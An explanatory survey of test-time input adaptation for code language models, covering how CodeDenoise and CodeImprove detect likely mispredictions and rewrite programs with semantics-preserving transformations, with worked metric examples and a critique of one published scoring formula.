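# Rewriting program inputs at test time to reduce the errors of code language models

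## What input adaptation is and why code models need it

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input. Some code models write programs or describe them in English, but most work on input adaptation concerns models that give a program one label from a fixed list. Such a model can mislabel one version of a program but correctly label another version that does the same thing. Input adaptation uses this inconsistency to try to correct the errors of a deployed model, called the target model, while leaving the model itself unchanged. It picks out the programs that the target model has probably mislabelled and rewrites them without changing what they do. The target model then labels the rewritten versions.

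### What the models do

In vulnerability detection, the model reads a function written in C and decides whether it contains a security flaw. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2019) built the usual dataset for this task in *Devign*. They searched the histories of four open-source projects for security-related changes, had a team of security specialists judge by hand which changes fixed a vulnerability, and took the vulnerable functions from the code as it stood before each fix. The public version holds 27,318 functions from two of the projects, the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. By Zhou and colleagues' count, about 45% of these functions are vulnerable, so a program that always answered "clean" would be right roughly 55% of the time. In *CodeImprove*, Rathnasuriya, Zhao and Yang (2025) measured an accuracy of 62.74% for a trained model on the test portion, only about 8 percentage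 points higher.

The defect prediction dataset contains 33,822 C and C++ programs from CodeChef, a programming-contest site. Each program has one of four labels, based on what happened when the site ran it: no defect (11,362 programs), wrong output (13,656), timeout (5,101) or runtime error (3,703).

In functionality classification, the model predicts which contest problem a program solves. Programs that solve the same problem get the same label, even if their approaches differ. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) uses four such datasets, each with between 104 and 1,000 possible labels.

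Most of the experiments use two models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. CodeBERT learned general patterns from a large body of code and accompanying English text. GraphCodeBERT also takes in a program's data flow, meaning which variables supply the values of which others. Engineers fine-tune either model for a task by training it further on labelled examples of that task. The number of errors left to repair after fine-tuning varies widely by task. Rathnasuriya and colleagues found that fine-tuned CodeBERT was wrong on about 37% of test functions in Devign and 18% of test programs from CodeChef, while Tian and colleagues found it wrong on only 2% of the functionality dataset with 104 labels.

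### Same behaviour, different answer

A semantics-preserving transformation changes the text of a program and leaves its behaviour as it was. The simplest case is renaming an identifier, which is a name the programmer chose for a variable, function or type. Tian and colleagues describe a sorting program that a fine-tuned CodeBERT labelled "Selection Sort" although it was a bubble sort. One of its variables had the name `a1_selection`. When they changed that name to `count`, the model gave the correct label. The Python function below is an illustration that uses the first of these names, not their program:

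```python
def f(a):
    for a1_selection in range(len(a)):
        for j in range(len(a) - 1 - a1_selection):
            if a[j] > a[j + 1]:
                a[j], a[j + 1] = a[j + 1], a[j]
```

The function swaps neighbouring elements that stand in the wrong order, which is what makes it a bubble sort. The computer does the same work whatever the outer counter is called. The rename is safe only if it covers every occurrence of the old name and if the new name is not already in use in the program. A loop allows another kind of rewrite:

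```python
def f(a):
    count = 0
    while count < len(a):
        for j in range(len(a) - 1 - count):
            if a[j] > a[j + 1]:
                a[j], a[j + 1] = a[j + 1], a[j]
        count += 1
```

Loop rewrites can mislead a model too. Li, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation*, had a model summarize each of three versions of a Java function in one line: the original, a copy with a `while` loop in place of the `for` loop, and a copy with new variable names. The three summaries all differed, ranging from "create the table names for the given table" to "create the types of the types". Such rewrites also need care. The original loop contains a `continue` statement, which still advances the counter in a `for` loop but not in a `while` loop, so the rewrite has to advance the counter just before `continue` or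 the program may never finish.

Some transformations labelled "semantics-preserving" do change what a program does. Li and colleagues, for example, include deleting print statements, which changes the program's output, even if that rarely matters for the task. Other rewrites on their list are strictly equivalent, such as turning `x < y` into `y > x`. Across code completion, summarisation and search, they found that renaming identifiers and inserting or deleting statements affected the models most.

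Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 papers that test for this brittleness using the same basic procedure. The tester transforms a program, runs the model on both versions and records a failure if the answers differ. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, which makes the procedure easy to run. Asgari and colleagues warn that a model that screens code for vulnerabilities could miss one because a developer wrote the code in a different style. They also note that for some tasks a transformation changes the correct answer, so a different answer is not a failure in those cases.

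A tester treats a changed answer as a defect in the model, but for someone who has to keep using the model it is also a chance to get a correct answer, since at most one of two different labels can be right and it may be the second. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) argue in *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence* that code models still make errors when their training data is up to date because they rely on surface patterns in a program's text. They also argue that many failures come from a mismatch between the form of the input and what the model has learned, not from an inability to do the task. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis. The Selection Sort example fits it well, but we cannot tell from one example how many errors are of this kind.

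### The problem stated formally

Let M be the target model, x a program and c its correct label. The model computes a probability for every possible label, and M(x) is the label with the highest probability. If M(x) ≠ c, the input is a misprediction. Let E(x) be the set of valid programs that behave like x. The aim, which Tian and colleagues state in nearly these terms, is to find a program x′ such that

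x′ ∈ E(x) and M(x′) = c,

without knowing c.

The last condition makes the problem hard and splits the work into two steps, detection and rewriting. Detection estimates whether M(x) is wrong. Rathnasuriya and colleagues express this as a score V(M, x) and a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the original label stands. Otherwise, the input is flagged and rewritten. The other inputs are left alone because rewriting takes time and can turn a correct label into a wrong one.

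Input adaptation must also search E(x) for a suitable x′. E(x) is enormous, because a program may contain many names and loops and each of them can be changed in many ways, and most members of the set don't help. Tian and colleagues tried 20 randomly chosen names in place of `a1_selection`, and none of them gave the correct label. The search also can't check its result against c, so it must use a proxy, such as a change of label or a rise in some measure of the model's confidence. For some inputs, there may be no suitable x′ at all.

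The relative importance of detecting mispredictions and rewriting inputs depends on the number of labels. With two labels, as in Devign, changing an answer corrects it if it was wrong and makes it wrong if it was right. A perfect misprediction detector would make rewriting unnecessary, because one could reverse the label of every flagged input. With four labels or 104, one can know that an answer is wrong without knowing which answer is right, so correcting it depends more on the rewrite.

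### Where input adaptation stops

In the strict sense used here, input adaptation changes none of the target model's weights (the numbers that a network learns in training) and uses no correct labels for inputs received after deployment. It may use auxiliary models trained beforehand. CodeDenoise, Tian and colleagues' method for replacing misleading names, uses a separate network to propose new ones. CodeImprove, which searches over structural rewrites, attaches small classifiers to the inner layers of a copy of the target model. Both methods therefore need access to the target model's internals.

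Fine-tuning is the usual alternative. It needs new labelled examples and produces a new model that has to replace the deployed one. The new model may answer differently on any input, including inputs the old model handled correctly. Fine-tuning is also slower. When Tian and colleagues used it as a baseline for 18 models, it took about 133 hours in total, against 36 for CodeDenoise. An engineer could also combine the two approaches by adapting inputs to a fine-tuned model.

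Test-time training is more similar to input adaptation. It also adapts to each input without needing a correct label, but it does so by updating the model's weights. One version trains the model on a task built from unlabelled data, and another trains it to make more decisive predictions. *When to Ponder* (2026) applies the idea to code generation. Its system tracks how badly the model reconstructs the current context and updates the weights only when that error suggests there is something to learn.

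*On-the-Fly Adapting Code Summarization on Trainable Cost-Effective Language Models* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents AdaCom, a system for adapting models that write comments for code. Its approach falls between fine-tuning and test-time training. The paper's premise is that learning from one training example often makes the model worse on another. For each new piece of code, AdaCom looks for training examples that the model represents in a similar way internally. If it finds suitable ones, it retrains the model's last few layers on them before generating the comment; otherwise it leaves the model unchanged. The labels come from the training data, so nobody has to label the new code, but the retraining changes the model's weights.

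On one dataset, AdaCom raised the BLEU-4 score, a measure of word overlap with a human-written comment, by an average of 14.9% over seven models. The smallest model's 40.6% gain raised that average considerably; the other six gained between 8.4% and 19.6%. Over nine test sets, the same small model gained an average of 8.3%, or about 4.3% without the dataset from the first experiment. The retraining added between one and four seconds per input. Too much retraining can also lower the score. In one case that Cai and colleagues report, the score reached 84.84 after 11 passes over the retrieved examples but had dropped to 47.79 after 15. Input adaptation avoids this problem because it does no training at test time.

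The idea of changing a program to suit a tool is older than its use with neural networks. van Tonder and Le Goues (2020), in *Tailoring Programs for Static Analysis via Program Transformation*, applied it to static analysers, tools that look for bugs without running the code. PHPStan, an analyser for PHP, used to raise false alarms when a program assigned a value to a variable inside the condition of an `if` statement, and the problem stayed open for more than a year. van Tonder and Le Goues wrote a short template that moves the assignment to the line above. Applying it at 27 places in two large projects removed 82 false alarms, since one such assignment can cause several. The project is restored to its original state after the analysis.

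That is effectively input adaptation, but PHPStan's users could identify exactly which pattern it mishandled, and a person could write the fix by hand. Nobody has a list of the patterns that CodeBERT mishandles, so methods for code models have to find both the patterns and the fixes automatically.

### Counting corrections and damage

Three measures recur in the results. For example, suppose the target model labels 80 of 100 programs correctly and 20 wrongly. A detector flags 15 programs, 12 of which the model mislabeled. Rewriting the flagged programs corrects 6 of the 12 wrong labels and makes 1 of the 3 correct labels wrong.

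The correction success rate (CSR) is the share of mispredictions that become correct, but papers differ in which mispredictions they count. If a model makes 20 mispredictions, of which 12 are identified and 6 are corrected, Tian and colleagues divide by all mispredictions and get 6/20, or 30%. Rathnasuriya and colleagues divide by only the identified mispredictions and get 6/12, or 50%. Comparing CSRs between papers therefore means little unless they use the same denominator.

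The mis-correction rate (MCR) is the share of originally correct predictions that become wrong, here 1/80, or 1.25%. A small MCR can still hurt, because correct predictions usually outnumber wrong ones. With CSR in the first sense, the change in accuracy is

CSR × error rate − MCR × original accuracy,

or 0.30 × 0.20 − 0.0125 × 0.80 = 0.05. Accuracy goes from 80% to 85%, as a direct count confirms: six programs gained and one lost.

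AUC, short for area under the curve, measures the detector alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two correct predictions have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction, three are in the right order and one (0.6 against 0.7) is not, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Unlike CSR and MCR, AUC does not depend on the threshold.

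### Familiar code and unfamiliar code

A code model can make errors on code that closely resembles its training data. It can also make errors because of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the code in training and the code in use, for example when the code comes from a new project or another programming language. These two kinds of error call for different detectors. A detector that looks for unusual inputs may catch many errors under shift but still miss errors on ordinary functions.

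Rathnasuriya and colleagues open with shifts in code data as one reason models deteriorate, but their experiments concern familiar code. They call an input out-of-scope if the model cannot handle it, which in practice means that the model mispredicts it. According to *code_x_glue_cc_defect_detection*, TensorFlow's catalogue page for the public Devign data, the people who compiled the data pooled the projects before splitting the functions into training, validation and test sets. The sizes of these sets match those in the CodeImprove experiments, so the test functions there very likely come from the same two projects as the training functions. A gain on those test functions is therefore weak evidence that the method would help with code from another project.

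Code models can perform much worse on unfamiliar projects. In Cai and colleagues' work on comment generation, one model scored 44.73 on BLEU-4 in the ordinary setting and 11.52 when the test code came from projects absent from its training data. AdaCom raised the second score to 35.19, but it did so by retraining on commented code from the new projects, which input adaptation does not need.

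## Deciding which inputs to rewrite

Rewriting every input, without a misprediction detector, can make correct predictions wrong. Tian and colleagues tested this with CodeDenoise on defect prediction, using three models pre-trained on code (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5). Without its detector, CodeDenoise turned an average of 13.32% of correct predictions into wrong ones, compared with 0.28% with the detector. CodeDenoise replaces the names that contribute most to the current label, so when that label is right, it removes the names that the right answer depends on. Rewriting every input also took longer, at 5.10 hours in total for the three models, compared with 3.03 hours with the detector.

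They also tried the opposite extreme and used the correct labels to pass CodeDenoise exactly the programs that each model had mislabelled. CodeDenoise corrected 40.67% of these mispredictions, compared with 21.12% when it relied on its own detector. The correct labels aren't available in deployment, but the experiment gives an idea of what the rewriting step could do on its own.

We can compare the three set-ups by how much each changes accuracy. The models had an average accuracy of 83.9% before adaptation, so about 16.1% of their predictions were wrong. With a perfect detector, correcting 40.67% of those errors adds about 6.6 percentage points. With CodeDenoise's own detector, the net gain is about 3.2 points. Rewriting every input also rewrites all the mispredicted ones, so it should correct about as many errors as using a perfect detector and add the same 6.6 points. But it also makes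 13.32% of the correct predictions wrong, which lowers accuracy by 11.2 points. The models would end up about 4.6 points less accurate than with the original inputs.

By these figures, CodeDenoise's cautious detector prevents about 98% of the damage that rewriting would do to correct predictions, but it misses about half of the mispredictions that rewriting could have corrected. A better detector could therefore roughly double the number of corrections without any improvement in the rewriting.

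### Confidence in the output

The cheapest way to detect errors is to look at the probabilities that the target model already computes. A classifier produces a score z for each of its C labels, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest probability the model assigns to any label. If a defect predictor gives its four labels probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, its maximum softmax probability is 0.70.

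Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_C ln p_C)

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has the same share. In the example it is 0.91, out of a possible 1.39 for four labels. If the probabilities were 0.70, 0.30, 0 and 0, the highest probability would still be 0.70, but the entropy would fall to 0.61 because only two labels would share the probability.

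Two other measures run more than one version of the model. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the model several times on the same input and averages the predicted probabilities. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several models trained separately from different random starting points. If the runs or models favour different labels, the averaged probabilities are spread more evenly across the labels.

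Rathnasuriya and colleagues tested ten measures of this kind on vulnerability detection and defect prediction, using CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on English text. The highest AUC was 0.624, not far above the 0.5 of guessing, and came from Monte Carlo dropout with CodeBERT on vulnerability detection. Ensembles did worse, with AUCs between 0.507 and 0.571. On vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, the ensemble flagged wrong and correct predictions at nearly the same rate (44.4% and 43.9%).

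The differences between the simpler measures in this study are hard to interpret. With two labels, the probabilities sum to 1, so maximum softmax probability, entropy and margin (the gap between the top two probabilities) must all rank inputs in the same order of confidence and should have the same AUC. The published AUCs for CodeBERT on vulnerability detection are 0.552, 0.414 and 0.473. An AUC below 0.5 can mean that the ranking is reversed, but correcting for that gives 0.552, 0.586 and 0.527, which still differ. The three published figures can't all come from the same model outputs under the usual definitions, so they shouldn't be used to decide which measure is best. The broader finding holds up better, since 0.624 would still be the highest AUC in the study after correcting every reversed ranking.

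More recent results support the same conclusion. Rathnasuriya and Yang repeated the test on vulnerability detection with DeepSeek-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B, two models much larger than CodeBERT. Maximum softmax probability had AUCs of 0.621 and 0.615, and entropy had 0.617 and 0.616, so the two measures performed almost equally here. Monte Carlo dropout did no better than maximum softmax probability, and ensembles did worse, at 0.580 and 0.559. When the models wrote code instead of labelling it, four confidence measures had AUCs between 0.466 and 0.666.

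Rathnasuriya and colleagues argue that confidence predicts correctness poorly here for two reasons. First, researchers designed most of these measures for images, where a small change to the input usually has a gradual effect, whereas a small change to a program can change the output abruptly. Second, a code model attends to different aspects of a program at different layers, such as structure at one and variable names at another, and a measure based on the final output misses this. The same study tests the point about layers, because it includes detectors that examine the model's internals, but it doesn't test the comparison with images.

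### Agreement under renaming

CodeDenoise ignores the model's probabilities when it looks for errors. It renames identifiers at random and checks whether the label survives. The idea comes from randomized smoothing, a technique for image classifiers that adds random noise to an image many times and treats a label as reliable only if most of the noisy copies get the same one. Tian and colleagues had to replace the noise with something suited to code, since adding a small random number to each character of a program would produce nonsense. Their detector works as follows:

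1. Parse the program and list its identifiers.
2. Draw a random whole number between 1 and a limit θ, and pick that many identifiers at random.
3. Replace each of them with a name from the model's vocabulary that the program does not already use.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N renamed copies.
5. Run the target model on every copy and find the most common label. If it differs from the label of the original program, flag the program.

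By default, θ is 1 and N is the number of identifiers in the program, so a program with six identifiers gets six copies, each with one identifier renamed. Suppose the model labels the original "timeout", two of the copies "timeout" and the other four "wrong output". The most common label is "wrong output", so CodeDenoise flags the program. It then looks for a better replacement name rather than adopting "wrong output" as its answer. The detector itself needs only the target model's labels, so it would also work with a model that someone can query but not inspect.

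With its default settings, the detector tends to miss wrong labels that depend entirely on one misleading name. It makes n copies of a program with n identifiers and changes one name in each, so any particular name changes in only one copy on average. Most copies keep the misleading name and the wrong label, and the program passes as correct. The detector is better suited to labels that many different renames can change. The bubble sort with a variable called `a1_selection` may be a difficult case. Replacing any one of its other five identifiers did not correct the label, though it may have produced a different wrong one.

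Raising θ changes more names per copy, and raising N makes more copies. Tian and colleagues varied one setting at a time and averaged the results over their 18 models. CSR here counts all mispredictions.

| Setting | CSR | MCR | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (θ = 1, N = number of identifiers) | 21.91% | 0.09% | 0.48 |
| θ = 3 | 23.95% | 0.16% | 1.03 |
| θ = 5 | 26.08% | 0.29% | 1.70 |
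| N = 3 × number of identifiers | 24.66% | 0.08% | 0.87 |
| N = 5 × number of identifiers | 25.99% | 0.08% | 1.63 |

Raising θ or N corrects more errors and takes more time, but raising θ also makes more correct predictions wrong, because renaming five identifiers at once can change a correct label. Using more copies, each with one renamed identifier, makes the majority vote less dependent on chance, so CSR rises without an increase in MCR. At the 18 models' average accuracy of about 90%, raising θ from the default to 5 adds roughly 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, while using five times as many copies adds roughly 0.4 for about the same running time. Raising N first is therefore the better use of extra time. Tian and colleagues kept both settings at their lowest values so that the system would respond quickly.

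They also compared renaming with DeepGini, another measure based on the model's output. For an input with probabilities p₁ to p_C, DeepGini is

1 − (p₁² + … + p_C²)

The DeepGini score is zero if one label has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. For the earlier example of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the score is 0.475. Tian and colleagues replaced the renaming detector with DeepGini and left the rest of CodeDenoise unchanged. Average CSR fell from 21.91% to 16.91%, and average MCR rose from 0.09% to 0.52%.

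Most of the difference comes from certain tasks, such as defect prediction, where the DeepGini version corrected an average of 9.6% of mispredictions and the renaming version corrected 21.1%. The averages were closer over the 12 functionality classification models, at 17.5% and 19.7%. Output confidence thus seems to be a poor guide to errors in defect prediction, as the AUCs above also suggest, but a reasonable one in functionality classification, where a model has to recognise which of 104 or more problems a program solves.

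The comparison may also be a little unfair to DeepGini, which needs a threshold. Tian and colleagues chose the threshold that flagged the most mispredictions in the training set while flagging fewer than 5% of the correct predictions. Models tend to be more confident on programs they trained on than on new ones, so a threshold that suits the training set may not suit the test set. Tian and colleagues did not report AUC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold, for either detector.

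### Agreement between layers

A network processes its input in layers, each working on the output of the one before. *DISSECTOR* (Wang, 2020) presents Dissector, which validates inputs to deep learning models by checking whether the intermediate layers support the final label. If most layers indicate "timeout" for a program and the final answer is also "timeout", there is more reason to trust the answer than if the earlier layers had indicated "no defect". In Wang's experiments, Dissector had an average AUC of 0.8935 and added only 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds to the running time.

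CodeImprove adapts this approach to code. An intermediate layer outputs a list of numbers rather than a label, so Rathnasuriya and colleagues build sub-models that turn those numbers into labels. Sub-model k consists of the target model's first k layers, with their weights frozen, followed by a small new classifier. They train each classifier on labelled examples of the task and use dropout at layer k to make the sub-models more varied. The training happens once, before deployment, and took about 15 to 21 minutes on an older graphics card.

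For a new program, let ℓ be the label that the target model predicts, and let qₖ(ℓ) be the probability that sub-model k gives to that label. The sub-model's score is

sₖ = qₖ(ℓ) + Bₖ if ℓ is the top label of sub-model k,
sₖ = qₖ(ℓ) − Bₖ otherwise.

Bₖ is the gap between the probability of ℓ and that of its strongest rival in the sub-model. A sub-model that agrees with the target model by a wide margin thus adds a bonus, and one that clearly prefers another label imposes a penalty. If rₖ is the rival's probability, both lines simplify to sₖ = 2qₖ(ℓ) − rₖ, which lies between −1 and 2. The validity score of the program is the weighted average over the sub-models:

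V = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The weights wₖ follow a scheme taken from Dissector.

Take an invented program that the target model labels "no defect", and suppose there are three sub-models with weights of 1, 2 and 3.

| Sub-model | Weight | No defect | Wrong output | Timeout | Runtime error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
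| 3 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Sub-model 1 predicts "wrong output" by a margin of 0.40, so its score is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. Sub-model 3 makes the same prediction as the target model by a margin of 0.05, so its score is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. The weighted average is (−0.20 − 0.30 + 1.50) / 6, or about 0.17. Rathnasuriya and colleagues use a threshold of 0.2 in a defect prediction example. With that threshold, CodeImprove would flag this program even though the deepest sub-model makes the same prediction as the target model.

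In the CodeImprove paper's example, the target model wrongly labelled a C program "no defect". The program's validity score was 0.0221, far below the threshold. After CodeImprove rewrote some declarations, comparisons and increments, the model gave the correct label, "wrong output", and the score rose to 0.7377. CodeImprove uses the validity score first to flag a program and then to choose between rewritten versions of it. A high score means the sub-models support the label, which makes the label more likely to be right but doesn't guarantee it.

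CodeImprove's AUCs ranged from 0.781 to 0.924, well above those of the output measures. The last two columns of the table below give the shares of wrong and correct predictions that CodeImprove flagged.

| Task and model | Dissector AUC | CodeImprove AUC | Wrong flagged | Correct flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection, CodeBERT | 0.850 | 0.876 | 70.4% | 13.7% |
| Vulnerability detection, RoBERTa | 0.819 | 0.825 | 60.4% | 14.7% |
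| Vulnerability detection, GraphCodeBERT | 0.757 | 0.781 | 47.2% | 13.0% |
| Defect prediction, CodeBERT | 0.889 | 0.911 | 57.9% | 3.0% |
| Defect prediction, RoBERTa | 0.828 | 0.924 | 58.1% | 3.1% |
| Defect prediction, GraphCodeBERT | 0.873 | 0.909 | 56.1% | 3.3% |

CodeImprove beat Dissector in all six cases, but usually by a small margin. Dissector already achieved most of the improvement over output confidence, which suggests that looking at the intermediate layers matters more than the particular formula.

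Detection also depends heavily on the trained classifiers. When Rathnasuriya and colleagues skipped the training and computed the score from the layers' outputs after a simple linear transformation, the AUCs fell to between 0.451 and 0.607. The intermediate layers seem to contain useful evidence about errors, but a detector needs labelled examples to learn how to use it.

CodeBERT mislabels about 18 in every 100 defect prediction programs. CodeImprove flags about 10 of these, along with two or three of the 82 that CodeBERT labels correctly, so roughly four in five flagged programs are mispredictions. Rewriting cannot correct the other eight or so errors, because CodeImprove does not flag them. On vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, about three in four flagged functions are mispredictions. A later section discusses what these rates imply for accuracy, especially when there are only two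 labels.

Rathnasuriya and colleagues did not include renaming in their comparison of detectors, so it has no AUC to compare with those of the layer-based methods. Renaming needs no training but runs the target model once for every copy, whereas the layer-based methods need labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

### Does the validity score use the correct answer?

The account above leaves out a condition in the published definition of Bₖ. Rathnasuriya and colleagues define Bₖ as the probability of ℓ minus the second-highest probability "if ℓ is correct", and as the highest probability minus that of ℓ "if ℓ is incorrect". Read literally, this definition requires knowing whether the target model's prediction is right in order to compute the score, but that is what the detector is supposed to estimate.

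For the invented program, the literal formula gives a different validity score depending on which label is correct, even though the probabilities are the same. If "no defect" is correct, the gap is zero for sub-models 1 and 2, because "no defect" is their second-highest label, and the score is 0.35. If "no defect" is wrong, the gap is zero for sub-model 3, and the score is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.2, CodeImprove would therefore flag the program only when "no defect" was wrong. If the AUCs were computed this way, they would partly reflect the correct answers given to the formula.

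"Correct" could instead mean that the sub-model's top label matches the target model's prediction. The score would then depend only on probabilities, as it does in the worked example. The accompanying explanation supports this reading because it describes ℓ as the most probable label in the "correct" case and contrasts ℓ with "the actual highest" in the other case.

Results on CodeImprove's project page also fit the label-free reading. When Rathnasuriya and colleagues apply their equations to sub-models built without dropout, the AUCs for vulnerability detection are 0.850, 0.819 and 0.757, which match Dissector's to three decimal places for all three models. Under the label-free reading, if there are two labels and a sub-model gives ℓ a probability of p, the rival gets 1 − p, and the score is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. The project page describes Dissector's score as based on the proportion between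 the best prediction and the next ones. If that means ℓ's share of the two probabilities, it is just p. Averaging 3p − 1 over the layers would then rank programs in the same order as averaging p, so the two methods would have the same AUC.

Under the literal reading, each sub-model would give a correct prediction the larger of p and 3p − 1, and a wrong prediction the smaller. Every pair of programs that Dissector ranks correctly would stay in the right order, and some of the pairs it ranks wrongly would be corrected. The AUC could not be lower than Dissector's and would almost certainly be higher, so three exact matches would be very unlikely. On defect prediction, which has four labels, the two formulas no longer give the same ranking even under the label-free reading, and the published AUCs differ. They are 0.891, 0.903 and 0.898 without dropout, against 0.889, 0.828 and 0.873 for Dissector.

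The label-free reading is therefore much more likely, at least for the detection results. The matching AUCs don't show whether CodeImprove also avoids using the correct label when it scores rewritten programs in the later search. If it used the label there, the search would be steered towards rewrites that give the right answer, and the reported accuracy gains would be too high. Anyone building on those gains should check in the released code that the scoring function never receives the correct label.

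### Flagging errors to ask for labels

A detector can also select inputs for a person to check. *Enhancing Deployment-time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (Wang, Lenihan and Wang, 2025) presents Prom, a Python toolkit that uses statistical tests to find inputs that a deployed model has probably got wrong. Prom is designed for distribution shift, for example when programs run on a new processor or contain unfamiliar code patterns. In tests on 13 models across five tasks, it identified an average of 97% of mispredictions.

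This is far above the 47% to 70% of mispredictions that CodeImprove flagged, but the figures are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differ, and changed conditions may make errors easier to spot. A detection rate also means little without the share of correct predictions that the detector flags, since a detector that flagged every input would catch every misprediction.

Prom uses correct labels for up to 5% of the inputs it flags to train the model further. Wang and colleagues found that this could bring performance back to about the level reached during training. Because Prom does not rewrite inputs, it is not strictly an input adaptation method, but its detection step could still be useful in a rewriting system, particularly if deployment code differs from training code. An engineer could rewrite the flagged inputs immediately and send a few to a person for labelling, although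 rewriting would do harm if too many flags were false alarms.

Rathnasuriya and Yang propose two more detectors for classifiers. One would make small changes to the model to create several sub-models and measure how much their outputs vary. The other would measure how far the model's internal representation of a program is from a typical representation of each label, and flag programs that are far from all of them. They give no AUC for either proposal, so it isn't yet known whether either detector improves on the sub-models in CodeImprove.

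## Replacing misleading identifier names

Tian and colleagues presented CodeDenoise in 2023 as the first input-denoising technique for code models. It changes only the identifiers in a flagged program, and it has to choose which name to replace and what to replace it with. It can correct an error only if names affect the label that the target model predicts.

### How much names influence code models

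*Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka et al., 2023) describes a short C function that leaks memory. A fine-tuned CodeBERT gave it a 95% probability of being vulnerable. When the researchers renamed its variables from `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, names that the model associated with clean functions, the probability fell to 23%, although the leak was still there.

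Rahman and colleagues also renamed the variables throughout the Devign test set. They gave vulnerable functions names that were common among clean functions in the training data and absent from vulnerable ones, and did the reverse for clean functions. CodeBERT's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerable functions it catches, fell from 0.61 to 0.52. When they chose the new names at random, the score stayed at 0.61, and they concluded that only carefully chosen names reveal the problem.

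However, F1 is a poor basis for that conclusion. About 45% of Devign functions are vulnerable, so a model that called every function vulnerable would have an F1 score of about 0.62. F1 can therefore stay the same while accuracy falls sharply. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured accuracy instead and found that replacing each identifier with a random one from elsewhere in the dataset lowered CodeBERT's accuracy on Devign from 63.47% to 57.24%, about 2 points better than always answering "not vulnerable". On functionality classification with 104 labels, accuracy fell less, from 97.96% to 95.76%.

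Names also help models, so removing them all is not a solution. Gao and colleagues found that replacing every identifier with a placeholder such as `VAR_0` lowered a model's F1 score for suggesting function names by 13% in Java and 30% in Python. Their method, CREAM, trains a model to make a separate prediction from the names alone and subtracts part of that prediction from the final scores. CREAM raised CodeBERT's accuracy to 62.01% on the renamed Devign functions and slightly, to 64.05%, on the original functions. Unlike CodeDenoise, CREAM requires retraining the model.

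In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether models do badly on renamed code only because the new names are unfamiliar. They trained and tested GraphCodeBERT on renamed code. One task was code search, in which the model has to find the function that matches an English description. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all searches of 1 divided by the right function's position in the results. Even with this training, replacing all names in Java code with random strings lowered the score from 70% to 17%, but replacing only the variable names lowered it to 68%. Different kinds of names apparently carry much of the same information, so a model can do without one kind if it still has the others.

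Misleading names do more harm than uninformative ones. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, compared them in another code search experiment:

| Names in the code | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.05 | 93.98 |
| Placeholders such as `var0` | 72.77 | 79.81 |
| Names from an unrelated function | 37.06 | 45.82 |

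The figures are mean reciprocal ranks in percent. GraphCodeBERT lost less than CodeBERT, but still about half of its score. CodeT5's one-line summaries of functions became worse in the same order, scoring 22.64, 16.75 and 11.69 for overlap with a human summary. Search and summarisation may exaggerate the effect, because the English description often uses the same words as the names. Shen and colleagues found much smaller effects in large language models when the answer could be worked out from the surrounding code.

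A small test of vulnerability repair also suggests that models depend on names. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) took 10 functions that existing models had repaired correctly and gave the local variables other sensible names. The models then failed on 40% to 70% of the functions. Because the test included only successful repairs, renaming could only make the results worse, and the test doesn't show whether renaming would have fixed any failures.

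Most of this evidence is about bad names turning correct predictions into wrong ones. CodeDenoise depends on names also causing some of the errors on ordinary programs, so that changing the names corrects them.

### Finding the name to replace

CodeDenoise uses the target model's attention weights to estimate which names contributed most to the model's label. The models are transformers, which split a program into tokens, such as names, keywords and symbols. Each layer updates its representation of a token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the attention weights determine how much each one contributes.

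If wᵢⱼ is the weight of token i in layer j, and there are n layers, the token's score is the average

Wᵢ = (wᵢ₁ + … + wᵢₙ) / n.

CodeDenoise discards tokens that are not identifiers. A name that occurs several times has a score for each occurrence, and CodeDenoise keeps the largest. Adding the scores would favour names that occur often. CodeDenoise then ranks the names from highest to lowest score.

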